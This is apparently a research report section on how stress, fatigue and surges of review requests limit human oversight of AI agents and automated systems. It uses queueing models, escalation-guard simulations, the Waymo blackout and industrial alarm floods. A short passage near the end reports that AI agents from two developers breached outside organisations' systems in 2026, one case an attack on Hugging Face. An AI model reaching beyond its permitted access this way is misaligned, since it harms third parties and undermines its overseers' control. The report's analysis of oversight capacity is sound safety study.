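To study acute stress separately from time pressure, researchers need to frighten or embarrass people without rushing the task they measure. A common method is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants go through a mock job interview. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes how the fear of being judged raises cortisol levels.

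The laboratory study *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress* induced acute stress and found no loss of monitoring. In its task, a distracting symbol appears shortly before the target that participants must respond to. The distractor sometimes points to the correct response and sometimes to a wrong one, and people normally learn how useful it is and adjust how much attention they give it. The stress procedure raised participants' cortisol, blood pressure and reported anxiety, but in the first experiment they handled the distractors much as before, and those who felt more stressed adjusted no worse.

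This result is evidence against the idea that stress always damages attention. It doesn't show that an overseer would be unaffected, because the task used simple symbols, whereas an overseer may have to notice an unfamiliar failure spread over several screens. Narrowed attention should do the most harm when the decisive clue is somewhere the person isn't looking, and the symbol task barely tests that.

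High stakes also create pressure. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made decisions with AI advice under low or raised stakes, without a tighter deadline. Those with more at stake took longer but tended to keep their own correct answers less often when the AI was wrong, though this effect was moderate and uncertain. Across the whole experiment, people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice, so the extra time people took under raised stakes may have come from worry rather than better checking.

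Experience can be a weakness under some kinds of pressure. *Pressure in the spotlight* explains that people who feel watched may perform worse because they start to control each step of a skill that normally runs automatically. Researchers have found this mostly in physical skills, such as those used in sport, but also in some mental tasks. A senior operator might lose a fluent routine when managers crowd into the control room, while a beginner may struggle because anxiety takes up attention that an unfamiliar task needs.

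### Long, quiet shifts

An overseer may already be tired or distracted when an emergency begins. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research on people who supervise automation and lose track of what it is doing. In one early laboratory experiment, Wickens and Kessel found that people who no longer controlled a system responded to problems more slowly and less accurately. People whose minds wander while they read also understand less of the text. Both effects could leave an overseer with a poor understanding of the system when it fails.

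*Inhibiting the Physiological Stress Effects of a Sustained Attention Task* reports that monitoring is itself stressful for operators, despite a common view in industry that it demands little. The study examined muscle tension and breathing and had no control group, so it does not estimate how many failures a strained operator would miss.

This research suggests that people may not be fresh for an emergency after a quiet shift, although none of it tested people overseeing AI after a night without sleep. Frequent breaks might reduce this problem, but they would not give overseers more time when they have only ten seconds to respond.

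### Is some pressure good for people?

Many textbooks describe an inverted U, in which performance is best at medium arousal (how alert and activated the body is) and poor when people are drowsy or panicking. The idea is usually named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 used electric shocks to teach mice to choose between two boxes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. When the difference was obvious, they learned faster with stronger shocks across the whole range tested. The experiment studied learning in mice, and Yerkes and Dodson varied the shocks but did not measure arousal.

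The idea remains influential in research on demanding jobs. *Cognitive Impact and Psychophysiological Effects of Stress Using a Biomonitoring Platform* applies it to the alertness of air traffic controllers. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), which uses time pressure to try to improve people's mental arithmetic, calls such pressure "a mixed blessing". According to the earlier work it cites, time pressure can sharpen focus but can also raise anxiety and cause more errors.

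Drowsiness and panic plausibly both impair detection, but the inverted U is much less useful for predicting how a given overseer will perform, because researchers rarely know in advance where the peak lies. If people do better under a deadline, they were below the peak; if they do worse, they were above it; and if nothing changes, they may have been on either side. Comparing two conditions therefore cannot contradict the theory. A proper test needs at least three levels of arousal and a prediction, made before the experiment starts, of which level is best. The deadline experiments described above compare only two levels of time pressure.

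People can also do better under pressure without becoming more alert. In the drone experiment, people with a reliable aid improved because they relied on it more. With an unreliable aid, the same change would have made them miss more of its mistakes.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Long before an emergency, organisations can shape how people will respond to pressure. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input while a person supervises. They are older automated systems, so the comparison applies to AI only by analogy.

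The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, reasoning that operators have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said that training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgment. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of the war's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a human to confirm the engagement, and the operator confirmed it against a misidentified target.

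The Navy relied more on human judgment, assigning several sailors to identify each radar contact and teaching them that parts of the AEGIS combat system could fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Kahn and colleagues report that AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. More distrust of AEGIS would therefore not have prevented the shootdown.

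Doctrine also determines what happens when time runs out. Patriot's default was to engage. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it did not identify itself and time was short. Such rules set an overseer's criterion in advance. An organisation that uses AI agents makes a similar choice when it decides whether an unreviewed action goes ahead or stops.

We can't tell from either case how much stress contributed. The Vincennes crew also faced a deadline, a battle and a warning that made an attack seem likely, and the effect of stress can't be separated from the effects of these. The Patriot incidents also involved faults in displays, software, procedures and training. Analysts chose these cases because they ended in disaster, so the comparison leaves out crews who made the right decision under similar stress. Kahn and colleagues say that time limits,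 workload and stress can increase or reduce automation bias, but they leave those effects out of their analysis.

### From a laboratory timer to an emergency

Participants who ignored the 60-second timer in the alien puzzles only lowered their chance of a $3 bonus, whereas an overseer who takes too long in an emergency may be unable to prevent the harm. Participants also knew how much time remained and had every relevant rule on the screen. During a real incident, people often have to work out what is happening while guessing how long they have.

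Time pressure at work also tends to come from the number of cases rather than a countdown, as Rosbach and colleagues say of pathology. A pathologist with many slides to review can spend longer on one case by spending less on another. The ten-second limit removed that choice, so it may have made each image harder to judge than it would be in practice, while leaving out how extra time on one case reduces the time left for others.

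People in real emergencies have some advantages over participants in online studies. Trained crews can rehearse, consult colleagues and follow procedures, while most online participants were new to their task. Researchers could narrow the gap between these studies and real emergencies by using simulators to measure how often trained crews notice an AI system's mistakes.

A planner also cannot add up the effects of separate experiments. In the alien puzzles without a timer, people who received AI advice first on only some of the puzzles accepted more flawed advice than people who always received it first. With the timer, that difference disappeared. Time pressure and receiving advice first less often each increased reliance on the AI, but together they did not increase it further. Fatigue and a deadline might combine differently, since a tired person may be less able to cope with being rushed.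 An estimate that multiplies a basic error rate by separate factors for stress and time pressure assumes that the two effects multiply.

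## What happens when more failures arrive than people can review?

Even calm and accurate overseers can fall behind when failures surge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes this kind of overload among the ways that systems of many interacting agents can fail.

Most of the evidence on overload comes from mathematical models. Experiments on people who supervise several drones or coding agents at once add some direct measurements, mostly under calm conditions.

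### How a queue forms

Three quantities describe a queue of requests for review. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that arrive per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number that one reviewer can clear per hour, so a team of c reviewers can clear cμ. Utilisation is λ/(cμ), the share of the team's capacity that the requests use.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for building legal duties into the software that runs AI agents, applies a standard formula for how long a request waits on average before a reviewer picks it up:

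mean wait = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

P(wait) is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives, and cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity. As utilisation nears 100%, spare capacity approaches zero and the mean wait grows without limit.

If ten reviewers each clear 30 requests an hour, together they can handle 300. When 200 requests arrive an hour, the reviewers are busy 67% of the time, and a request has about a 17% chance of finding them all busy. The mean wait is that chance divided by the spare capacity of 100 requests an hour (0.17 ÷ 100 hours), or about 6 seconds. At 270 requests an hour, the mean wait is about 80 seconds.

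A manager might notice that these reviewers are idle a third of the time and cut the team to seven. Seven people could still keep up with 200 requests an hour, but the mean wait would rise from six seconds to about five minutes.

Now suppose that 600 requests arrive in one hour. The formula no longer applies, because arrivals exceed capacity. The team clears 300 requests and leaves a backlog of 300, so the last one to arrive waits about an hour. When the rate drops back to 200, the backlog shrinks by only 100 requests an hour and takes three hours to clear. Another 600 requests join the queue during those three hours. The one-hour surge therefore delays about 1,200 requests, by half an hour on average.

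### One cause, many requests

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which is reasonable when each has its own cause, such as an unusual invoice or a badly lit photograph. But agents often share a model, a supplier or a network, and one faulty update can make hundreds of them ask for help in the same minute. Operators of industrial plants face similar floods of alarms, and a power cut in San Francisco led many robotaxis to request help at about the same time.

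Requests can wait much longer when they arrive together, even if average utilisation stays the same. Suppose the 200 requests an hour come as two batches of 100, which keeps utilisation at 67%. If a batch reaches ten idle reviewers who take two minutes per request, the first ten requests start at once and the last ten wait 18 minutes. The mean wait is nine minutes, about 90 times as long as with independent arrivals.

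Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote centre that helps driverless vehicles when requests come in batches. They distinguish between responding immediately to at least part of a new batch and responding immediately to all of it. These two targets are the same when requests arrive one at a time, but a centre that meets the first may still leave most of a large batch waiting.

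Making the operation bigger doesn't solve this either. When requests are independent, random fluctuations matter less as an operation grows. But Daw and colleagues prove that if batches grow in proportion to the staff, the queue keeps jumping at random however large the operation gets. A company that doubles both its fleet and its operators is no better protected if one fault now affects twice as many vehicles.

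They nevertheless conclude, partly from 2018 data on how often test vehicles needed help, that remote centres require far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Fewer people are needed because vehicles that need help at different times can share operators. This advantage shrinks when many vehicles need help at once, which is when a driver in each car would be most useful.

Incidents can also set off further incidents. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may mislead it again. If each incident triggers 0.5 more on average, each original incident produces an average total of two, including itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Reviewers then have twice as many incidents to handle, and the incidents arrive in clusters.

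*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) looked for such clusters in two sets of agent records. The researchers tested predictions on 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents from one set, and used 950 task runs from the other, in which 270 of 9,017 decisions failed. In both sets, a model that took earlier incidents into account predicted later ones better than a similar model that did not. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and some of the incident labels are provisional.

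Better prediction doesn't prove that one error caused the next, because some sessions may have been harder throughout. Either way, a recent error is a reason for an overseer to watch that agent more closely. The records show clustering within a single agent's work, so they can't show how often many agents fail together.

### Stop or proceed

When more requests arrive than people can answer in time, the surge causes delays if the system blocks unanswered actions, and missed failures if it lets them proceed.

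Besanson argues that a system should stop when people can't review its actions in time. In his example, an agent that wants to place an order of €50,000 or more must wait up to ten minutes for a manager's approval, and the system refuses the order if no answer comes. If unanswered orders went through instead, the requirement for human approval would disappear whenever the managers were overloaded.

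In the surge described above, if requests leave the queue after ten minutes, the ten reviewers reach about 350 of the 600 in time and the other 250 expire. A stop default blocks those 250 actions, including many harmless ones, while a proceed default lets them all go ahead without review. Even reviewers who never made a mistake would miss 42% of the failures in the surge if failures were spread evenly among the requests.

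It also matters whether expired requests leave the queue. If reviewers work through every request in order, including expired ones, they will be too late for about 1,000 requests, half of which arrive after the surge has ended.

Reviewers could try to hurry instead. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, a timer nearly halved the time per case for people who saw the AI's advice first, but it also reduced the share of flawed advice they rejected from 59% to 41%. If reviewers in the surge sped up by the same proportion and caught failures at the same rates, they would reach all 600 requests and catch 41% of the failures. If they didn't hurry, they would catch 59% of the failures they reached, but only 34% of the total.

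Hurrying would be better if unreviewed actions go ahead by default, but much worse if they are stopped by default, because unreviewed failures then do no harm while they wait. With a stop default, careful reviewers would let through 24% of the failures, compared with 59% for those who hurried. These figures come from a game and only illustrate the trade-off, but they suggest that an organisation should choose its default before telling reviewers how fast to work.

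Stopping can be unsafe. A driverless car that stops at a junction may block an ambulance, and an agent that halts halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable. In such cases, finishing the current step or returning to an earlier state might be a safer default, but someone has to build and test that option before a surge of failures arrives.

### Reviewers who tire

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer's hundredth decision is as good as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. A software guard scores the risk of each action a coding agent proposes, allows those with low scores, and escalates the rest to the reviewer. Turan used 125 actions, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

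The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action follows a simple rule:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the share caught falls to half by the 50th review and stays at one in five from the 65th onwards.

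| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, escalating all requests let more dangerous ones through than escalating only some. The extra requests used up attention that the reviewer needed for the dangerous ones.

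Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the result shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike any real one, and never takes a break or recovers. The result also depends on the order of the actions. When the guard escalates everything at a capacity of 25, the reported share of dangerous actions let through is 57%, but the same curve would let through just over half if those actions were spread evenly.

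Even when reviewers are tired, escalating fewer actions helps only if the guard is good enough at picking out the harmless ones. If the guard chose at random which actions to escalate, escalating everything would be best, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, and those that skip review are never caught. An organisation therefore needs to know how well its guard works before using fatigue as a reason to show people fewer actions.

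### When the AI itself gets worse

A guard that worked well last month may not work well during an incident. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an AI system that drifts between a stable state and an unreliable one, while cases that need a human wait in a queue. Their best policy sends a case to a person when

expected cost of leaving the case to the AI ≥ cost of a review + cost of the extra delay for later cases

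Under this rule, the policy escalates only riskier cases as the queue grows, because delays do more harm. When the AI becomes less reliable, risk rises and the policy escalates more cases, as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion. Both may happen at once in an incident, so the right threshold could move in either direction.

Wang and Rachev also prove a limit that applies to any policy. Some cases are too risky to leave to the AI. If these cases arrive faster than the team can clear them, averaged over good and bad periods, either the queue grows forever or the AI decides some of them. The only remedies are to add reviewers or accept fewer cases.

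Waits can be long even when the average arrival rate is below that limit. Suppose the ten reviewers from the earlier example, who can handle 300 requests an hour, receive 200 an hour for 80% of the time and 600 an hour for the remaining 20%. The average is 280, so the queue will eventually shrink after each bad period. But a bad period of an hour would still leave someone waiting an hour.

Wang and Rachev simulated a content moderation team with five reviewers and ten new items a minute. With a fixed escalation threshold, the rate of severe errors was 40.85%. A policy that responded to queue length reduced it to 4.65%, and one that also responded to the AI's reliability reduced it to 2.54%.

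The first comparison makes the flexible policies look better than they are. Under the fixed threshold, an average of only 0.22 items were waiting or under review, which implies that the system escalated about one item in 40 and left the reviewers idle nearly all the time. The improvement from 4.65% to 2.54% is a fairer measure of the value of knowing that the AI has become less reliable. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 items a minute, but five reviewers who clear 1.2 each would clear only 6, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

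Wang and Rachev's simulation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, while the reviewer in Turan's simulation tires but has no queue or deadline. Combining the two simulations could change the advice, because a policy that escalates more cases when the AI gets worse also tires reviewers by giving them more work. Wang and Rachev suggest adding fatigue to their model in future research.

### One person, several machines

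Robotics researchers have long asked how many robots one person can supervise. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for controlling groups of drones, describes a common measure called fan-out. Its simplest form divides the time a drone can work alone after an instruction by the time it takes to give one. If a drone works alone for 60 seconds and an instruction takes 10, one person can handle about six drones. That estimate assumes that the drones need instructions at different times. If all six need one at once, the last drone waits 50 seconds.

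Fan-out is less useful when machines rarely need individual instructions. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six trained pilots at the drone delivery company Wing. In hour-long simulated shifts, each pilot supervised about 27 to 31 drones in flight and later about 76. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements and other body signals. A computer model had predicted overload both times, but measured workload stayed mostly in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

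Adams and colleagues say their study debunks the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones. But it had only six participants, too few to support such a strong claim, and they all did the harder session second, when they had more practice. The university also ran the study jointly with Wing, which would benefit if regulators allowed more drones per pilot.

The drones also avoided trouble mostly on their own, and the pilot's main decision was whether to pause the whole service, which is a single decision whether 30 drones are in the air or 76. The results suggest that the number of separate decisions matters more than the number of machines. They don't show what would happen if 76 drones each needed a different decision.

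Near the end of each session, the researchers also changed a line of text to show weather in which the pilots should have paused deliveries. The pilots knew roughly when to expect an update, yet a few had still not paused almost six minutes after it appeared, probably because they hadn't noticed it. Their workload was normal at the time, so measuring workload would not have revealed the miss.

Coding agents need more individual attention. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who often run several agents at once, eight of whom usually ran three. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was working on what. One developer who ran five or six agents was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them, which in queueing terms is close to 100% utilisation.

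A developer may be unable to read all the code that even one agent writes. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, an agent that writes without a break produces at least three and a half times as much as its overseer can read. Developers must therefore choose what to check, and with several agents they must also choose which agent's work to check first.

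A better display can ease part of this burden. Long and colleagues built a tool that helps developers divide up the work, records what each agent does and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported that keeping track took less effort.

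But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tool made it easier to see which agent needed help, but no easier to judge the agent's work. A 63% higher rate of finished tasks also means more code to review per hour, and a count of finished tasks doesn't measure how many defects the developers let through.

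## What happened in real incidents that reached many overseers at once?

In several incidents, people received too many signals at once and responded late or overlooked the most important one. The best-documented case involving AI happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when driverless taxis sent more requests for help than remote staff could promptly answer. Industrial control rooms had similar surges decades earlier. It isn't possible to calculate a detection rate for any of these incidents, because nobody has published how many failures the overseers could have caught.

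### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software is unsure, the car sends a request to a remote assistance agent and waits until a person confirms whether it is safe to go.

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account of the blackout in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators. The power failure affected nearly a third of the city, and 829 Waymo cars were in that area at some point between noon and 11 PM. For the first few hours, they crossed junctions where the traffic lights were out without notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests to agents for confirmation began to rise far above the usual volume, and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM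 and began to park its cars or send them back to the depot.

During those 11 hours, the cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds, or about two per car. Waymo attributes some of these stops to dark traffic lights and others to congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary traffic. Regulators count such a stop when a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it can't always tell whether the car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop.

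Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so few cars were completely stuck. But the figure doesn't measure how long each car blocked the road before driving on.

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. Between about 3 and 8 PM, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. If that was a single call, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes.

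The mayor, Daniel Lurie, also sent text messages to Waymo's chief executive, which Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes. Together, the three accounts give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 PM | Traffic lights start to go dark |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation behind the power cut and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
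| About 3:00 PM | City dispatchers start calling the hotline |
| 4:00 PM | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still operating and is monitoring the situation |
| About 5:00 PM | Requests from cars rise far above normal |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
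| 5:46 PM | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 PM | Reports to the city about stopped cars peak |
| 8:24 PM | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Reports peaked after the suspension, which is consistent with a backlog taking time to clear. Some people may also have waited to report a car until it had blocked the road for a while.

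The city's staff were overloaded too. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. Most of these calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, but dispatchers couldn't handle them while on hold with Waymo.

The hotline should have been a backup that let people on the street report a car whose own request had gone unanswered. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had delayed the hotline too. The city had already had trouble with the hotline one evening in June 2025, when dispatchers spent a total of 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

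### Too few people, or too slow a decision?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. They respond when a car sends a request and don't watch the cars continuously. Even if all 70 had dealt only with the blackout, each would have had about 12 cars in the affected area. The figures date from February, and Waymo has not published how many people were on duty on the evening of the blackout.

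Some of the agents work in the Philippines, and a member of the Board of Supervisors asked Waymo how it could justify relying on them in a local emergency. The typical one-way delay on the connection to centres abroad is only a quarter of a second, so distance alone can't explain the delays. The division of roles may have mattered more, since The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car.

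The order in which agents answered requests could also have made the jams worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of such a jam can't move even if its request is answered first. Smith suggests that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He calls this speculation, and he wrote most of it before Waymo had explained what happened.

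The managers who had to decide when to halt the whole service were another group of overseers. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

Waymo's representatives told the supervisors that the delay occurred partly because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They said it was also because Waymo's protocol was to complete passengers' trips already under way rather than cancel them.

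The right moment to act is easier to identify afterwards. If the surge in requests was the first clear sign of trouble, the managers took about 55 minutes to act. But dispatchers had been calling the hotline since about 3 PM, which would make the delay nearly three hours. It is unclear whether those calls reached the people who could suspend the service.

### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

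Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should help managers act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, its representatives said they had given hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

Marking the region works because most of the requests were about much the same question, so one person can confirm the power is out for hundreds of cars. But it also means that cars cross more dark junctions without a human check. This is safe if the checks rarely prevented a mistake. Waymo implies that they rarely did in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which describes them as a precaution from its early deployment. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it has not published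 how often an agent told a car to wait.

Some critics want spare capacity as well as fewer requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Extra remote staff would not help if the disaster also cut off wireless communication, a possibility Smith raises. The cars would then need a way to get out of the road safely on their own.

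Tesla (2026) told the Commission that its cars completed every ride that day. Those cars have driver-assistance software and a person behind the wheel, so each had its own overseer and no request had to wait in a queue. The comparison illustrates a disadvantage of sharing overseers between cars, but Tesla is a competitor and did not say in that passage how many rides it provided.

Many Waymo cars stalled again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the mayor's complaint that the cars struggled with growing crowds and traffic until they blocked key streets. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* adds that some cars reportedly ran out of battery power and that tow trucks took hours to get through the same congestion. An alert about dark traffic lights would not have detected this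 surge, because it had a different cause.

Since then, the city and the company have relied more on keeping cars away from expected trouble. In October, robotaxis had to stay out of the city's northern waterfront during Fleet Week, a large public event. In November, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before a storm arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Several cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. Such a pause prevents the surge altogether, but only if someone anticipates the problem, and no forecast would have warned of the substation fire.

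### How regulators responded

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also include standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff. The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, three days before the fireworks.

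A rule about response times leaves the company to work out how many people it needs. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported in May that a state senate bill would go further by setting ratios for remote operators. A fixed ratio would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't depend on how many cars can run into trouble at the same time.

The California Public Utilities Commission has dealt with the blackout less directly. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to Waymo's expansion, but in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), commission staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review and approved the expansion in August. Before approving it, they required Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions.

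San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to take up disaster planning early in its current review of the rules. The Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, instead covers matters such as permits, airports and exemptions. It leaves only the transport of unaccompanied minors for the rest of that early stage.

### Alarm floods in a reactor and a refinery

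Plant operators call this kind of surge an alarm flood. The best-known examples come from automated plants without AI, so they apply to AI oversight only by analogy. But official investigators examined them closely and could reconstruct what the operators had seen.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny found in its 1979 report that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Operators took eight minutes to discover that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor core suffered severe damage.

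The flood of alarms can't fully explain that longer delay, because the operators had much more than the first few minutes to find the problem. A light on the control panel also misled them. It showed that the relief valve had lost the electrical signal that opened it, and they took this to mean the valve had closed.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported in 1997 that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and act.

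The operators didn't realise that a shut valve was causing liquid to build up. The control system showed the valve as open, just as the light at Three Mile Island had wrongly indicated that a valve was closed. In both accidents, operators had to find a silent failure among many genuine alarms. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to doubt the misleading display, but would not have corrected it.

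Waymo could answer requests from many cars in San Francisco at once by marking the region as blacked out. The alarms at the Milford Haven refinery, however, concerned different pieces of equipment, and operators had to combine them to understand what was happening. An organisation whose AI agents all fail in the same way may be able to respond to them all at once, as Waymo could, but if one fault causes many different symptoms, its overseers will face a problem more like the refinery's.

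### Days or months before anyone noticed

In 2026, AI agents from two developers reached the systems of outside organisations, and the known delays are far longer than those in San Francisco. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

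Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Anthropic would have disclosed an April incident three to four months after it happened. The company must have noticed the incident before disclosing it, so detection took less time.

OpenAI dated another incident to 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. Its report was out by 25 September, so the company noticed within five days.

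These delays are evidence of how long a failure can go unnoticed, but the dates don't show that the overseers were overloaded. A stalled taxi is obvious to everyone stuck behind it, whereas a developer may have to search its records to find out what an agent did. More reviewers would shorten the delays only if they checked the relevant records.

Any average of such delays would also be too low, because it can include only discovered incidents, and those that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing.

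### What nobody has counted

Waymo has not published the two numbers needed to calculate a detection rate for the blackout: how many of the cars' decisions were wrong and how many of those errors an agent caught. It also has not published how many requests its agents received. The agents answered late, but whether they also answered less accurately is unknown. Agents in a hurry might have approved unsafe crossings, as people under a timer accepted more flawed advice in the laboratory, or they might have checked each request as carefully as usual and let the queue grow.

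In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent questions to seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles. None disclosed how often remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The available figures come largely from Waymo, the company whose performance is in question. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that at a conference with regulators in January, Waymo cited trade secrets and declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline. It released the count of 1,593 stops and the times three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that a Waymo manager conceded the company "did not perform well" in its communication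 with the city.

The city's records provide an independent but rough check. They contain 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. The two sides differ even on how often first responders moved cars by hand. Waymo knew of two such cars, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

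People can also misread published numbers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but 1,593 was the number of stops, and Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

The DMV may now be able to provide better records of such incidents. It had previously learned of them only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report each time a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, how many minutes it was stuck, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely, so a car that waited half an hour for an answer and then drove on would not appear in the reports. At most 64 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout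 would have met that definition.

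## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

In three laboratory experiments, a second reviewer caught roughly a third, two-fifths and two-thirds of the failures the first had missed. But people who know that someone else is checking may put in less effort, and in some other experiments, pairs caught no more than one person working alone.

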